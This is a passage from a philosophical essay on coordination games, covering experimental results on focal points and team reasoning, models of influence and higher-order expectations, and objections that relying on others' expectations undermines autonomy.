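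In one game, Crawford and colleagues asked participants to imagine being paired with a University of Chicago student. Each could go to the Sears Tower, then Chicago's best-known building, or to the AT&T Building across the street. In the equal version, both players received $100 if they chose the same building. In the unequal version, the first player received $100 and the second $110 if both chose the Sears Tower, and these amounts were reversed if both chose the AT&T Building. In either version, they received nothing if they chose different buildings. In another game, students in a class played for real money by choosing X or Y. If their choices matched, each received $5 in the equal version, while one received $5 and the other $6 in the unequal version.

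Players often matched on the prominent label when the prizes were equal, but the labels lost much of their effect when the prizes differed even slightly. *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) reports that, in the most extreme cases, a difference of 2 per cent made players match less often than if they had chosen at random. The prize for matching was then about fifty times the amount in dispute, so this result is strong evidence against Schelling's conjecture.

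People can do worse than chance when the two sides lean in opposite directions. If 70 per cent of players on each side choose the option that pays them more, two opponents match 42 per cent of the time, and the same is true if 70 per cent on each side choose the option that pays the other more. A player who expects her partner to choose the option that pays him more has a reason to give way, but if he reasons the same way, they fail to match. Crawford and colleagues explain their results with a "level-k" model, in which people reason only a few steps about each other. In this model, a prominent label only breaks ties between equal payoffs.

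Isoni and colleagues think that goes too far. They cite games from a 2017 study by Faillo and others in which two players tried to choose the same one of three options. One option paid 10 to the first player and 9 to the second, and another paid the reverse. Sixty-nine per cent of players chose the third option when it paid 9 to each, but only 5.6 per cent did when it paid 9 to one and 8 to the other, although it still stood out. So a small conflict of interest need not prevent a match if there is an even-handed option that pays neither player much less than the alternatives.

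Isoni and colleagues also tested whether hiding the conflict would help. Two players saw a table with two discs on it, and each claimed whichever discs they wanted. They kept what they claimed unless both claimed the same disc, in which case neither earned anything. In some games each player had one disc nearer to them, which suggested a way to divide the discs. The discs could be worth slightly different amounts to the two players. When each player knew only their own values, neither could tell whether their interests conflicted, yet they coordinated no better than players who knew about the conflict, and perhaps worse. When neither knew the exact values, the position of the discs helped more, but still less than when there was no conflict.

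Players who knew only their own values seem to have found it hard to ignore them. Taking the other player's perspective should have helped. A player who did so would have realised that her partner could not see her values and so could not be guided by them. Both players could, however, see where the discs were.

### Settling on the worse option

Players may also coordinate on an outcome that leaves everyone with less than they could have had. In a simpler stag hunt than Aumann's, hunting the stag together gives each hunter a payoff of 4, hunting it alone gives 0, and hunting hares gives 3 whatever the other does. A hunter should therefore go after the stag only if she thinks the other is at least 75% likely to do the same.

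Ann and Bob each estimate how likely hunters in their valley are to go after the stag, then average their estimates with equal weights.

| Ann's and Bob's estimates | What they do without averaging | Average | What they do after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.5 | Ann hunts the stag and gets 0; Bob hunts hares and gets 3 | 0.65 | Both hunt hares and get 3 |
| 0.95 and 0.6 | Ann hunts the stag and gets 0; Bob hunts hares and gets 3 | 0.775 | Both hunt the stag and get 4 |

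Averaging leads to a match both times, and neither hunter is worse off than before. But with the lower estimates, they both hunt hares although both would prefer to share a stag. If they expect to hunt together often, Ann might do better to ignore Bob's doubts and hunt the stag alone once. She loses 3 on that hunt, but if Bob sees it and joins her from then on, she gains 1 on every later hunt and is ahead after four of them.

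If the two hunters both start above 0.75 and average only their own estimates, the average will also be above 0.75, so listening to each other cannot make them give up a stag they would have caught. They can lose it if they also listen to a third person. Suppose both start at 0.8 and a neighbour who is staying at home says 0.5. With equal weights, everyone moves to 0.7, and the two hunters settle for hares.

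Larger groups find it harder to reach the better outcome. In a minimum-effort game, each player picks a number from 1 to 7, and everyone's payoff depends on the lowest number anyone picks. *Coordination Results*, a set of slides from a classroom exercise, gives payoffs that follow the formula

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number chosen) − 0.10 × (own number).

If all players choose 7, each gets 1.30, and if all choose 1, each gets 0.70. A player who chooses 7 when another chooses 1 gets only 0.10. Any number is an equilibrium if everybody chooses it, since a player who alone went higher would pay more without raising the minimum, and one who alone went lower would lower the minimum and earn less.

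Suppose every other player will choose either 7 or 1, and each independently chooses 7 with probability p. With one partner, choosing 7 is best if p is above 0.5. With fifteen others, it is best only if p is above about 0.955, because a single player choosing 1 makes 7 the worse choice.

In the class, six students chose 1 in the first round and twelve in the second. Nine still chose 1 when the students played in pairs. When a new payoff table removed the penalty for choosing above the minimum, only one student chose 1, but twelve did so again when the old table returned. A single class is weak evidence, and the students had already seen the larger group fail before they played in pairs. But the drop toward 1 resembles the best-known result on games of this type. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), large groups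 also ended up at the lowest number.

The students who moved down to 1 had good reason to. Once several classmates had chosen 1, they had good evidence that someone would do so again, which made 1 the best reply. But if they had all stubbornly expected 7 and acted on it, each would have earned almost twice as much.

### Whose expectations prevail

In the minimum-effort game, the most cautious player sets the result for everyone. In Golub and Morris's model, influence depends instead on who wants to match whom. A group of three is enough to show how to calculate that influence when matching matters far more than being right.

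Suppose Ann and Charlie both expect a talk to start at nine minutes past the hour, and Bob expects three minutes past. All three know each other's views. Ann and Charlie want to arrive when Bob does, and Bob cares equally about matching each of them. A person's influence is the sum of the others' influences, each multiplied by the share of that person's wish to match that is directed at him or her. Bob's influence therefore equals Ann's plus Charlie's, and each of theirs is half of his. If the three influences add up to 1, Bob has one half, and Ann and Charlie have one quarter each. As matching comes to matter more and more, the arrival times approach

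0.25 × 9 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 9 = 6 minutes past.

Ann and Bob would have settled on the same time without Charlie. His agreement with Ann adds nothing to her side, because nobody but Bob is trying to match him. Network theorists measure this kind of influence with eigenvector centrality.

Private information can also lose its effect. Suppose everyone begins by thinking that the talk is equally likely to start at three or at seven minutes past, so they expect five on average. Each person then hears a private report that is right 90 per cent of the time. Ann hears seven, so she now expects 6.6 on average. But Bob may have heard something different, so she expects him to expect only 6.02. She expects him to expect her to expect 5.66, and by the eleventh order the figure is 5.02. If matching matters enough, what she should do depends mainly on these high-order expectations, and everyone arrives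 at about five minutes past, although most of them have good evidence that this is wrong. Golub and Morris show that, when people start from the same probabilities, this holds whatever the private reports are and whoever wants to match whom. If the true time had been common knowledge, everyone would have arrived then.

When people start from different views, the least-informed person's initial view can shape what everyone expects, an effect called the "tyranny of the least-informed". Well-informed people rely mostly on their evidence, so their initial views have little effect on anyone's expectations. The least-informed person still relies on his initial view, and the others have to allow for it if they want to match him. Golub and Morris find that this happens when his information is sufficiently less precise than everyone else's.

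Small misjudgements about other people can build up in a similar way. If each person thinks the people she wants to match are slightly more optimistic than she is, except when she is already near the top of the range, the group can settle near the highest expectation anyone might hold. Golub and Morris apply this to asset prices, which can become extreme when each trader thinks the people she trades with are slightly more optimistic than she is.

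These results show what happens as the wish to match comes to outweigh almost everything else. People who face disaster if they fail to match are roughly in this position, and in the model they do match. If matching is all that matters to them, they lose nothing by arriving together at the wrong time. But if they also need to be right, as generals do when they choose the hour of an attack, a shared mistake could be disastrous too.

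### When openness does raise the chance of a match

The corridor calculation shows why it helps when one person is more willing to give way than the other, as a parent is when searching for his toddler. Two friends or two strangers are more alike in this respect, and neither can create that difference alone.

A tie-breaking rule can assign people different actions according to their roles. In Oberlin, the original caller rang back and the other person waited. On Sugden's bridge, the driver who is further away stops. Everybody can follow the same rule without conflict because each person gives way in one role and stands firm in the other. People who often change roles will also take turns giving way, which protects the more accommodating ones from exploitation. Openness can still help when someone is unsure whether the rule applies. A driver who cannot judge which vehicle is nearer to the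 bridge can look for signs that the oncoming driver expects her to stop.

Rules work best when nobody has much to gain by ignoring them. The experiments with unequal prizes suggest that even a small gain may undermine a rule if people know exactly what each of them stands to gain, although an even-handed option can make a small conflict harmless. If Anna and Ben want a rule for the next time they get separated, each can ask what the two of them should do together and look for a rule they would both be willing to follow.

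## Whether reasoning as a group makes openness unnecessary

Anna and Ben can choose a rule in advance by asking what the two of them should do together. Some philosophers and economists think this is also the right question once they have lost each other, and that people who ask it can coordinate without first forming expectations about each other. If so, openness would solve a problem that arises only because each person reasons alone.

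The idea goes back to David Hodgson's *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967). Sugden, in *On David Gauthier’s Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, explains it with an example from football. A player with the ball is about to be tackled and must pass at once to a teammate, who must start running at the same moment. If the pass and the run both go left, the team has a 10 per cent chance of scoring. If both go right, the chance is 11 per cent. Otherwise it is zero. This is a Hi-Lo game, in which one way of coordinating is better for both players than the other. A player who reasons alone should go right only if he thinks the probability that his teammate will go right is more than 10/21, or about 48 per cent.

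Sugden imagines the coach telling them both, the day before, to go right if this happens. One player objects that going right is good for him only if his teammate does too, and that the coach has given neither of them a reason to go first. The coach is answering the question "what should we do?", while the player is asking what he should do given what he expects of his teammate.

Hodgson used a game of this kind against act-utilitarianism, the view that each person should do whatever has the best consequences overall. Two perfect act-utilitarians could both go left, because if one goes left, the best thing the other can do is go left too. Rule-utilitarians follow the rule that would have the best consequences if everyone followed it, so they both go right.

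### The steps of team reasoning

Sugden and the economist Michael Bacharach developed Hodgson's insight into theories of team reasoning. A player who reasons in this way

1. ranks the possible combinations of choices by how good they are for the group,
2. looks for a combination that is better than all the others, and
3. does her own part in it.

In the version of Hi-Lo that pays each player 2 for matching on High and 1 for matching on Low, the first two steps pick out (High, High), so Anna chooses High without estimating how likely Ben is to do the same. In Aumann's stag hunt, the same steps lead each hunter to go after the stag.

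Gold and Colman distinguish two changes that a team reasoner makes, which are adopting the group's aims and treating the group as the agent that is choosing. In Hi-Lo the players already want the same thing, so only the second change makes a difference. Anna alone can choose High or Low, whereas the pair can choose (High, High). On this view, ordinary individual reasoning is a special case of team reasoning in which the team has one member.

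### Gauthier's two theories

Gauthier thought that individuals could solve the problem without this change. In his paper *Coordination* (1975), he accepted that maximising good consequences is not by itself a sufficient reason to choose High, so he added a principle much like the payoff-dominance principle that Harsanyi and Selten later adopted. He considered this in the spirit of individual maximising, because each player still attends only to the consequences of actions.

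Sugden objects that the principle, like the coach's advice, tells the players as a group how to do well. He compares Gauthier's position to faith in an authoritative book that states what rationality requires of everyone in every game. If such a book existed and everybody accepted it, each player could rely on the others to obey it. But one consistent book could recommend High and another Low, and individual rationality does not establish which has authority.

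Gauthier also considered matches that are equally good. In one example, set in 1910, a woman travelling from Leicester to London has told a friend that her train arrives at 12.05. When it is too late to communicate, they both realise that two trains arrive at that time, a Midland train at St Pancras and a Great Central train at Marylebone. Meeting at either station is worth 5 to each. The Midland train stands out because it carries more passengers, but Gauthier held that rational players cannot use this fact directly, because it does not affect their payoffs.

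Here Gauthier introduced the redescription that Gilbert criticised. Once the options are described as seeking the train that stands out or picking at random, there is a single best equilibrium for his principle to select. Sugden notices that Gauthier's players begin by talking about "our problem" and what "we need". They are already thinking as a pair before they redescribe anything.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier did depart from individual maximising. A "constrained maximiser" does her part in the plan that everyone would have accepted after rational bargaining, provided she is assured that the others will do theirs. Gauthier applied this reasoning only to cases like the prisoner's dilemma, where individual maximising leaves everyone worse off than they need be. Sugden argues that Hi-Lo belongs with these cases, since individual maximising does not guarantee the better match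 there either. Constrained maximisation then becomes a kind of team reasoning, with an imagined bargain in place of a group aim.

This seems right about the structure of Gauthier's theory, but the theory still depends on what people can tell about each other. Gauthier argues that being a constrained maximiser is advantageous when enough other people are constrained maximisers and people can recognise each other's dispositions well enough. An imagined bargain does not provide that knowledge. Gold and Colman make a similar point against a recent theory called virtual bargaining, borrowing the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's remark that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Anna may know exactly what Ben would have agreed to and still have no reason to think he will do it.

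### Leaving the other's beliefs out

Belief-less reasoning is a different proposal for reaching the better match without treating the group as an agent. Its standard example is a married couple, also called Ann and Bob, who are driving home separately. One must collect the children from the nursery and the other must buy dinner. Ann's office is nearer the superstore and Bob's is nearer the nursery, but Ann has left her phone at work. She reasons that they each want the best result, and that the best way to get it is for her to shop and for him to fetch the children. She concludes that she will shop and he will go to the nursery. She reaches her expectation about Bob as part of this conclusion and doesn't need it as a premise.

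Defenders of this reasoning argue that a decision-maker should use all the relevant information and ignore the rest. In their view, two rational people can't work out what to do in Hi-Lo by examining each other's beliefs, so those beliefs are irrelevant. They claim the two can tell from the payoffs alone which pair of actions is objectively the best means to both their ends.

The argument's weak step is the inference from which pair of actions is best to what Ann should do. She controls only her own part, and shopping is the best means to her end only if Bob goes to the nursery. She therefore still needs to predict what he will do, even though one way of predicting it fails.

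Even if the argument succeeds, it does not make openness unnecessary in every case. Suppose a colleague tells Ann that Bob expects her to fetch the children and has set off for the superstore. This information is relevant, so by the defenders' own principle she should use it and drive to the nursery. People using belief-less reasoning can ignore others' expectations only when they have no independent evidence of them. Its defenders also limit it to games in which one combination of choices is better for everyone than any other, so two friends cannot use it to choose between two equally good places to meet.

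### Suspending judgment

Schönherr (2021), in *Salience reasoning in coordination games*, argues that thinking about the other person's expectations too early can do harm. In his example, two friends have always met for lunch at McDonald's but could equally well go to Wendy's. On Lewis's account, one friend predicts from precedent that the other will go to McDonald's. She also assumes that he reasons as she does, and concludes that he expects her there. Schönherr thinks this further belief undermines her original prediction, because once she has a belief about where he expects her, her prediction of where he will go depends on that belief alone and no longer on precedent.

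He compares this to learning that a red light is shining on a chair, after which the chair's red appearance is no longer a reason to think it is red. But both friends are in the same position. If she may not rely on precedent, neither may he, and she loses her grounds for thinking that he expects her at McDonald's.

Schönherr's solution depends on the order in which the friends reason. When they begin to deliberate, each can suspend judgment about what the other expects. Each may then predict the other's choice from precedent, and only afterwards consider that the other has probably reasoned the same way. He offers this to explain how such reasoning could be permissible. The explanation works only if suspending judgment differs from thinking the possibilities equally likely, which is disputed.

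The argument is convincing when the belief about the other's expectation comes from something other than precedent. If a reliable witness tells Anna that Ben expects her at Wendy's today, she should go there, however many times they have met at McDonald's. The argument is less convincing in the case Lewis had in mind. If Anna thinks Ben expects her at McDonald's only because she thinks he is relying on precedent, then precedent still supports her prediction indirectly. Schönherr answers that it makes no difference where her belief came from. But she would not have the belief without the precedent, so precedent can hardly be irrelevant in the way the chair's appearance is.

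In one of Schönherr's variations, someone whom Ben trusts completely tosses a coin. She tells him that Anna will be at Wendy's if it lands heads, and tells him nothing if it lands tails. Schönherr thinks Anna may use precedent to the extent that she believes Ben has no expectation about her. If Ben would follow precedent nine times in ten after hearing nothing, the chance that he goes to McDonald's is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45 per cent, so Anna should go to Wendy's. Suspended judgment thus suits people who have not yet considered any evidence about each other's expectations, but they must still take such evidence into account when it arrives.

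Schönherr makes a parallel argument against the idea that people may simply follow an impulse towards the salient option. If Anna still feels drawn to McDonald's but learns that Ben will go to Wendy's, she should disregard the impulse. If she no longer feels it but knows that Ben does, she should go to McDonald's. In both cases, only her belief about Ben affects what she should do. Schönherr is responding to a suggestion of Gilbert's, but his argument is also a problem for Thalos's view that Sally can rationally press red because she is drawn to it. If Sally has any belief about what draws Joe, she should act on that belief.

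### Reasoning as "each of us"

Brown (2019), in *An intersubjective model of agency for game theory*, proposes that players think in terms of "each of us", which lies between "I" and "we". The phrase is singular, so each person still maximises her own payoff, but everyone who uses it includes herself in a plural "us". Brown finds it obvious that each of us ought to choose High in Hi-Lo. Anna is one of us, so she ought to choose it.

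A formal model supports this intuition. Each player assigns a probability that an action is "choiceworthy" for the other player, which means roughly that it seems fit for that player to choose. She also guesses what probability the other player assigns to each of her own actions. She multiplies the two probabilities to weight the payoff from each combination of actions, then chooses the action with the higher weighted total. In Hi-Lo, Brown's rules require both probabilities for High to be above one half. If both are 0.6, High scores 2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72 and Low scores 1 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. High also scores more than Low at every other permitted value.

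The meaning of these scores is harder to accept in a stag hunt. In Brown's version, two stag hunters get 6 each and two hare hunters get 4 each. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 2 and the hare hunter 5. When both players' probabilities of hunting the stag are 0.6, hunting the stag scores 2.64 and hunting hares scores 1.84, so the model recommends the stag. But a hunter who thinks her partner has a 60 per cent chance of hunting the stag can expect 4.4 from joining him and 4.6 from hunting hares. Brown avoids a contradiction by insisting that the model's probabilities do not predict what the other player will do. But a hunter who wants as much meat as possible has good reason to care what her partner will do. For some payoffs and probabilities, the model even recommends cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma.

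Brown's model builds a form of perspective-taking into the reasoning from the start. Anna has to guess how Ben judges her options, and the model gives her guess the same weight as her own judgment of his.

### When several combinations are equally good

If the entrance and the clock tower are equally good places to meet, a team reasoner finds two best combinations and has no instruction for choosing between them. Brown's model has the same limit. In the plain matching game, every probability is one half and both options score 0.25. Brown calls the problem "irresolvable" unless the players have information from outside the game.

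Bacharach's solution resembles Gauthier's redescription. In one of Bacharach's games, two players each see a page with nine triangles and a circle, and they win if they mark the same object. Suppose neither player can describe any triangle in a way that sets it apart from the others. Each then has three options. If both mark any object at random, their chance of winning is one in ten. If both mark a triangle at random, it is one in nine. If both mark the circle, they are certain to win. The game is now a form of Hi-Lo, and team reasoning recommends the circle. Sally and Joe could likewise see that "press the colour that stands out" is a better rule for the two of them than "press any colour".

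But "press the colour that comes first in the alphabet" would also guarantee a match, on blue. A team reasoner who compares rules may therefore find several that are equally good for the group, and then faces the same problem in choosing a rule as in choosing a colour. Sally would surely prefer the rule that leads to red, because it is the more obvious of the two, but it will help her only if it is also more obvious to Joe.

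Schelling accepted this without concern. He thought players should look for any clue they might share and use the best one, without asking whether it was rational. Sugden adapts one of his examples to the two trains. Suppose each friend slightly prefers St Pancras if they miss each other, so that being alone there is worth 1 and being alone at Marylebone is worth nothing. To choose St Pancras, someone reasoning individually then needs to be only four-ninths confident that the other will go there, rather than one-half. Schelling's players, who in his words need "an excuse, if not a reason", treat the difference as a clue pointing to St Pancras and imagine agreeing to follow it.

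A shared clue must be one that both people can perceive, and finding it can require perspective-taking. Suppose Anna and Ben are each shown the same ten discs and try to mark the same one. One disc is red and nine are green, and one of the green discs has a small nick in its edge. The red disc is the obvious choice to Anna, but Ben is colour-blind and can tell the discs apart only by the nick. If Anna asks what "we" should do but uses only her own description of the discs, she will mark the red one and he will mark the nicked one. Bacharach's theory can explain this failure because it takes the descriptions available to each player as given. To avoid the failure, Anna has to consider how the discs look to Ben.

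Conflicting interests make the problem harder. Suppose again that Anna gets 2 and Ben 1 for meeting at the entrance, and the reverse for meeting at the clock tower. The total is 3 at either place, so a team that adds up payoffs has no preference. Under Brown's rules, each person's favourite place is choiceworthy for that person, so they miss each other. Brown allows that known deference can solve the problem. If it is common belief that Ben defers to Anna, both treat the entrance as choiceworthy for both. When the two judgments have equal probabilities, Ben's score for the entrance is higher once those probabilities exceed about 0.59. Reasoning as "each of us" succeeds here because one person is prepared to yield and both know which one.

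### Knowing how the other is reasoning

Even when a single combination is best, Anna may doubt that Ben is reasoning as a member of a group. Gold and Colman allow for this doubt by saying that team reasoning leads both players to the best match if it is common knowledge that both are using it. For other cases, Bacharach introduced a probability, ω (omega), that any given player identifies with the group, that is, thinks of it as a single agent with a single aim. A team reasoner then chooses what is best on average for the group, allowing for the chance that the other player isn't a team reasoner.

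Aumann's stag hunt gives a sense of how large ω must be. Keep its payoffs of 9 for sharing a stag, 7 for hunting hares together and 8 for hunting them alone, but let the lone stag hunter get minus L, so that L = 0 is the original game. Suppose that the group's payoff is the sum of the two players' payoffs and that anybody who doesn't identify with the group hunts hares. Team reasoners should then go after the stag if ω is above

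(6 + L)/(8 + L).

An individual reasoner should do so only if the chance that her partner will hunt the stag is above (7 + L)/(8 + L).

| Loss to a lone stag hunter (L) | Threshold for a team reasoner | Threshold for an individual reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 0.889 | 0.944 |
| 100 | 0.981 | 0.991 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.999 |

Team reasoners can manage with less confidence than other agents about what their partners will do, but this advantage almost disappears when failure would be disastrous.

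Between the two thresholds, team reasoning lowers the individual's expected payoff. If L is 0 and ω is 0.8, a team reasoner hunts the stag and can expect 7.2 for herself, although hunting hares would give her an expected 7.8. Bacharach accepts such results because a team reasoner cares about the team's payoff. In one prisoner's dilemma that Gold and Colman discuss, the pair gets 5 in total if only one player cooperates and 2 if neither does. A team reasoner of Bacharach's kind would cooperate even if she were sure that the other would not, and would end up with nothing. This could be prudent only if she had made the group's aim her own.

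Sugden's theory does not require this sacrifice. People reason as a team only when they have reason to believe that the others will too, and when everyone stands to gain. A public announcement or experience of an established convention might give them that assurance. In his later work, a convention counts as a solution even if another would be better, as long as it gives each person more than she could guarantee herself. In Hi-Lo, matching on Low meets this condition. A team reasoner new to a community that always settles on Low would need to learn this before she could do her part.

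The philosopher Susan Hurley hoped that rationality could tell people which group to act as part of. An individual can see that a group she belongs to could bring about results she prefers to any she could achieve alone. But joining in brings Anna those results only if Ben joins in as well, so deciding whether to think as a team involves the same circularity as deciding whether to go to the entrance. Gold and Colman also object that Hurley's argument judges the group by the individual's aims without showing why those aims should have priority. Individuals' aims don't gain priority just because individuals make the choices. Strictly, the chooser is a person at a moment, and few people think that what someone wants at this moment should override the interests of her whole life. Gold and Colman suspect that any good argument for identifying with a group will turn out to be a moral one. Thalos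 similarly denied that prudence can settle the choice of unit.

Anna could perhaps infer how Ben is thinking from how she is thinking. According to social projection theory, most people expect others to behave as they do. Gold and Colman warn that decision theorists mostly regard it as irrational to choose High on the ground that this makes the other player more likely to choose it, since one choice does not cause the other. Anna can avoid this mistake by relying on how she thinks before she chooses. If she finds that she is inclined to ask what "we" should do, and she knows that Ben is like her in relevant ways, she has some evidence that he is asking the same question, though it is only as strong as the resemblance between them.

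A report of what Ben expects would often be more useful. If Anna learns that he expects her to choose High, she can infer that he will probably choose High too, whether he is thinking as a member of a team or making his best reply. Openness to his expectations, in the sense of using them as evidence, can therefore provide the assurance that Sugden's team reasoners require, and can protect Anna if she has misjudged how Ben reasons.

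### Testing team reasoning against its main rival

Most people choose High, so they must either be reasoning as a team or be forming a prediction that does not come from game theory. The main theory of how they might form such a prediction is cognitive hierarchy theory, a relative of the level-k model that Crawford and colleagues used. It begins with level-0 players, who choose at random or follow a simple cue such as salience. Level-1 players choose the best reply to level-0 players, level-2 players reply to level-1 players, and so on. In Hi-Lo, a level-1 player who thinks the other is choosing at random chooses High. A level-2 player expects this and chooses High too.

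Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (2010) tested the two theories against each other in experiments on coordination. Both theories predict that nearly everyone will choose High in Hi-Lo, so that result doesn't favour either one. An experiment can only separate them with a game in which the option people favour without reflection differs from the one they would choose by following the best rule for the pair.

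The evidence does not clearly favour either team reasoning or cognitive hierarchy theory. Gold and Colman count the work of Bardsley and colleagues among the evidence for team reasoning in games where the players share an interest. They also cite it for the finding that level-1 reasoning is the most common, followed by level-2. They caution that level-0 behaviour may vary from one game to another, which would let a researcher make cognitive hierarchy theory fit too easily by choosing that starting point after seeing the results.

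The dispute hardly matters for Anna's choice in Hi-Lo, because she should choose High with either kind of partner. It matters when the two kinds would choose differently. A level-1 partner who thinks most people's favourite number is 7 will write 7, while a partner looking for the best joint rule may write 1. Anna cannot infer which kind of partner she has from her own decision to reason as part of a team.

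## The objection that openness compromises autonomy

Suppose Anna learns that Ben expects her at the entrance, goes there and finds him. A critic could agree that she chose the best way to meet him and still object that she let him govern her. Autonomy is self-government in thought and action, and openness might compromise it in four ways:

- Something outside Anna moves her, instead of her own reasons.
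- She no longer forms her own beliefs.
- She cannot treat her choice as open while accepting Ben's forecast of it.
- She puts herself in Ben's power.

### Being moved from outside

Kant treated autonomy as a property of the rational will. Some philosophers in the same tradition argue that a will directed by someone else cannot be rational, because it makes no use of reasons. If Ben's expectation turned Anna towards the entrance as the wind turns a weathervane, without giving her a reason to go there, she would not be acting rationally.

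Someone who uses an expectation as evidence is not in this position. Anna goes to the entrance when she learns what Ben expects only because she wants to meet him. If she were avoiding him, she would use the same information to choose the clock tower. A strict Kantian could object that Anna still isn't autonomous, because she is pursuing something she happens to want, and for Kant a will is autonomous only when it acts on a law it gives itself. But that objection would apply to Anna's search however she decided where to look, so it isn't specific to openness.

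Thalos does not try to defend the open agent's autonomy. She calls her proposal anti-Kantian, because someone who takes a group's perspective is guided by other people's aims, whether or not she shares them. When two friends are looking for each other, each tries to make their choice depend on the other's. Thalos thinks Kant could never approve of this. She concludes that we should not treat autonomy as an unconditional requirement of rational choice.

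This concession is larger than it needs to be. A parent who ties his movements to his toddler's has given up some freedom in Thalos's sense, but he still decides whether to search, how to search and when to call for help. His choices depend on his son's as a sailor's course depends on the wind, and both he and the sailor still govern themselves.

Her account of impulses, which she calls a kind of compulsion, is harder to reconcile with the Kantian view. If Sally feels drawn to red and presses it because she knows of nothing against it, she has kept a veto but has no reason to prefer red to blue. A Kantian might think a veto is too little control, but it seems to be as much as anyone can have when several options are equally good. Nobody then has a reason to prefer one of them, and a person who waited for such a reason would never choose.

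### Forming one's own beliefs

Some philosophers think that a person knows something only if she reached the truth through her own intellectual abilities, just as a skilled archer who hits the target by a fluke has not fully succeeded as an archer. Enoch (2023), in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, quotes one of them, Ernest Sosa, as saying that we prefer truth that is "the work of our intellect" to truth that reaches us by chance or through some outside agency. If Anna adopts Ben's belief and it turns out to be true, the success seems to be Ben's.

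But learning from other people takes skill. Anna has to judge whether the stallholder is reliable, whether Ben still wants to meet her, and what he would do given his expectations. If she judges these correctly, she finds him partly through her own skill.

The objection is stronger against someone who moves towards another person's estimate without asking how he arrived at it. If Ann always goes halfway to Bob's estimate, she will do so whether he has watched the corridor for a month or has just walked in. The objection is strongest when she changes a belief merely because agreement would be useful. But she rarely has to do this, because people can coordinate their actions while holding different beliefs, as Ann and Bob did when they compromised on when to arrive for the talk.

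### Forecasting one's own choice

Ben's expectation is unusual evidence because it is about what Anna herself will do. If he is 80 per cent sure that she will go to the entrance, can she be 80 per cent sure of it too while she is still deciding? Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions of the view that deliberation limits such self-prediction. The weak thesis is that a person making a choice does not give any of her options a probability of one or zero, and the strong thesis is that she gives them no probabilities at all.

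Both versions resemble Kant's view that we can see an action either as a natural event with causes or as something a person does freely. In the version that Rabinowicz examines, an observer can predict what Anna will do, but Anna cannot predict it while she deliberates. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi defend the strong thesis, which Levi summed up in the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. If they are right, Skyrms's deliberators do something incoherent, because each starts with probabilities for her own options. Ann and Bob also do something incoherent if they average their estimates of whether they will both keep left.

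#### The arguments from betting

Spohn and Levi assume that the bets people would accept reveal their probabilities. Suppose a bet pays 100 if it rains. If someone is equally willing to buy or sell it for 45, her probability of rain is 0.45. The ratio of price to prize is her betting rate.

Spohn argues that nobody has a betting rate for her own options. Suppose Anna slightly prefers the clock tower, but would go to the entrance if doing so earned her more than 4 extra. If she is offered a bet that costs 10 and pays 15 if she goes to the entrance, she should take it and go, because her net gain would be 5. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same ratio of price to prize, but she should refuse it because her net gain would be only 2. Her choice depends on the net gain, so no single ratio separates the bets she should accept from those she should refuse.

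Rabinowicz replies that taking the bet is not the same as deciding to go. If Anna doubts that she will follow through, she may sensibly refuse a bet with a large net gain. Spohn's argument works only if she is certain that she will go once she has bet on it, and even the weak thesis rules out that kind of certainty.

Levi claims that an option is not open to Anna if she is certain she won't take it. Suppose the entrance is the better choice. She should then be willing to go there and also pay 100 for a bet that returns 100 if she goes, since she would lose nothing. Levi infers that her betting rate for going to the entrance, if she had one, would have to be 1, and her rate for the clock tower 0. The clock tower would then no longer be open to her, and advising her against it would be pointless. To preserve the possibility that she chooses badly, Levi concludes that she assigns no probability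 to going to either place.

Rabinowicz objects that Anna may be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them on its own. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may be willing to pull out and accelerate, but if he isn't sure he will pull out, he should not accelerate. Likewise, if Anna has any doubt that she will go to the entrance, a bet that can at best return her money is a bad one.

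Rabinowicz accepts a more modest argument. Offering Anna a bet on whether she will go to the entrance gives her a new motive to go there, so the offer changes the probability it was meant to measure. If probabilities were betting rates, she would have none for her present options. Rabinowicz concludes that probabilities are not always betting rates. He also describes an offer that would not influence her, in which she commits herself to a bet at a stated price without any idea whether she will buy or sell it. Suppose she thinks she is 60 per cent likely to go to the entrance, and the bet pays 100 if she does. At a price of 60, she expects to break even on either side. At a price of 50, she would expect to gain 10 as the buyer but lose 10 as the seller, so a cautious person would refuse. The price she accepts therefore reveals her probability, although people seldom have so little idea which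 side of a bet they will take.

#### Whether such a forecast has any use

Spohn also argues, more simply, that a person chooses the option she likes best, however probable it is, so there is no point in supposing that she has probabilities for her options. Rabinowicz answers that Anna may have had good evidence the day before about what she would choose, and that starting to deliberate does not undermine that evidence. Predicting her choice can also save time, since she need not think hard about an unattractive option that she is very unlikely to take.

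Letting agents assign probabilities to their own choices also helps to explain why some decisions are unstable. In one puzzle, a man believes that Death is waiting for him in either Damascus or Aleppo, having reliably predicted where he will go. Leaning towards Damascus gives him evidence that Death is there, so he starts to lean towards Aleppo, which gives him evidence that Death is there instead. Rabinowicz supposes that the man keeps revising the probability of his own choice. In a coordination problem, the same kind of evidence makes a choice more stable. If Ben is good at predicting Anna, leaning towards the entrance gives her evidence that he will be there, which makes her lean further.

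Levi replied to Rabinowicz in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. Alan Hájek rejects Levi's thesis in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), where he rebuts many of the main arguments for it and suggests further uses for the probabilities agents assign to their own choices while deliberating. Rabinowicz has the stronger argument about betting, since the fact that a belief is hard to measure does not show that nobody has it.

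Anna can use Ben's prediction about her without adopting it herself. His expectation that she will be at the entrance is a fact about him, and she can infer from it where he will go. She has to think that he regards her as sensible, but she does not have to predict whether she will be sensible.

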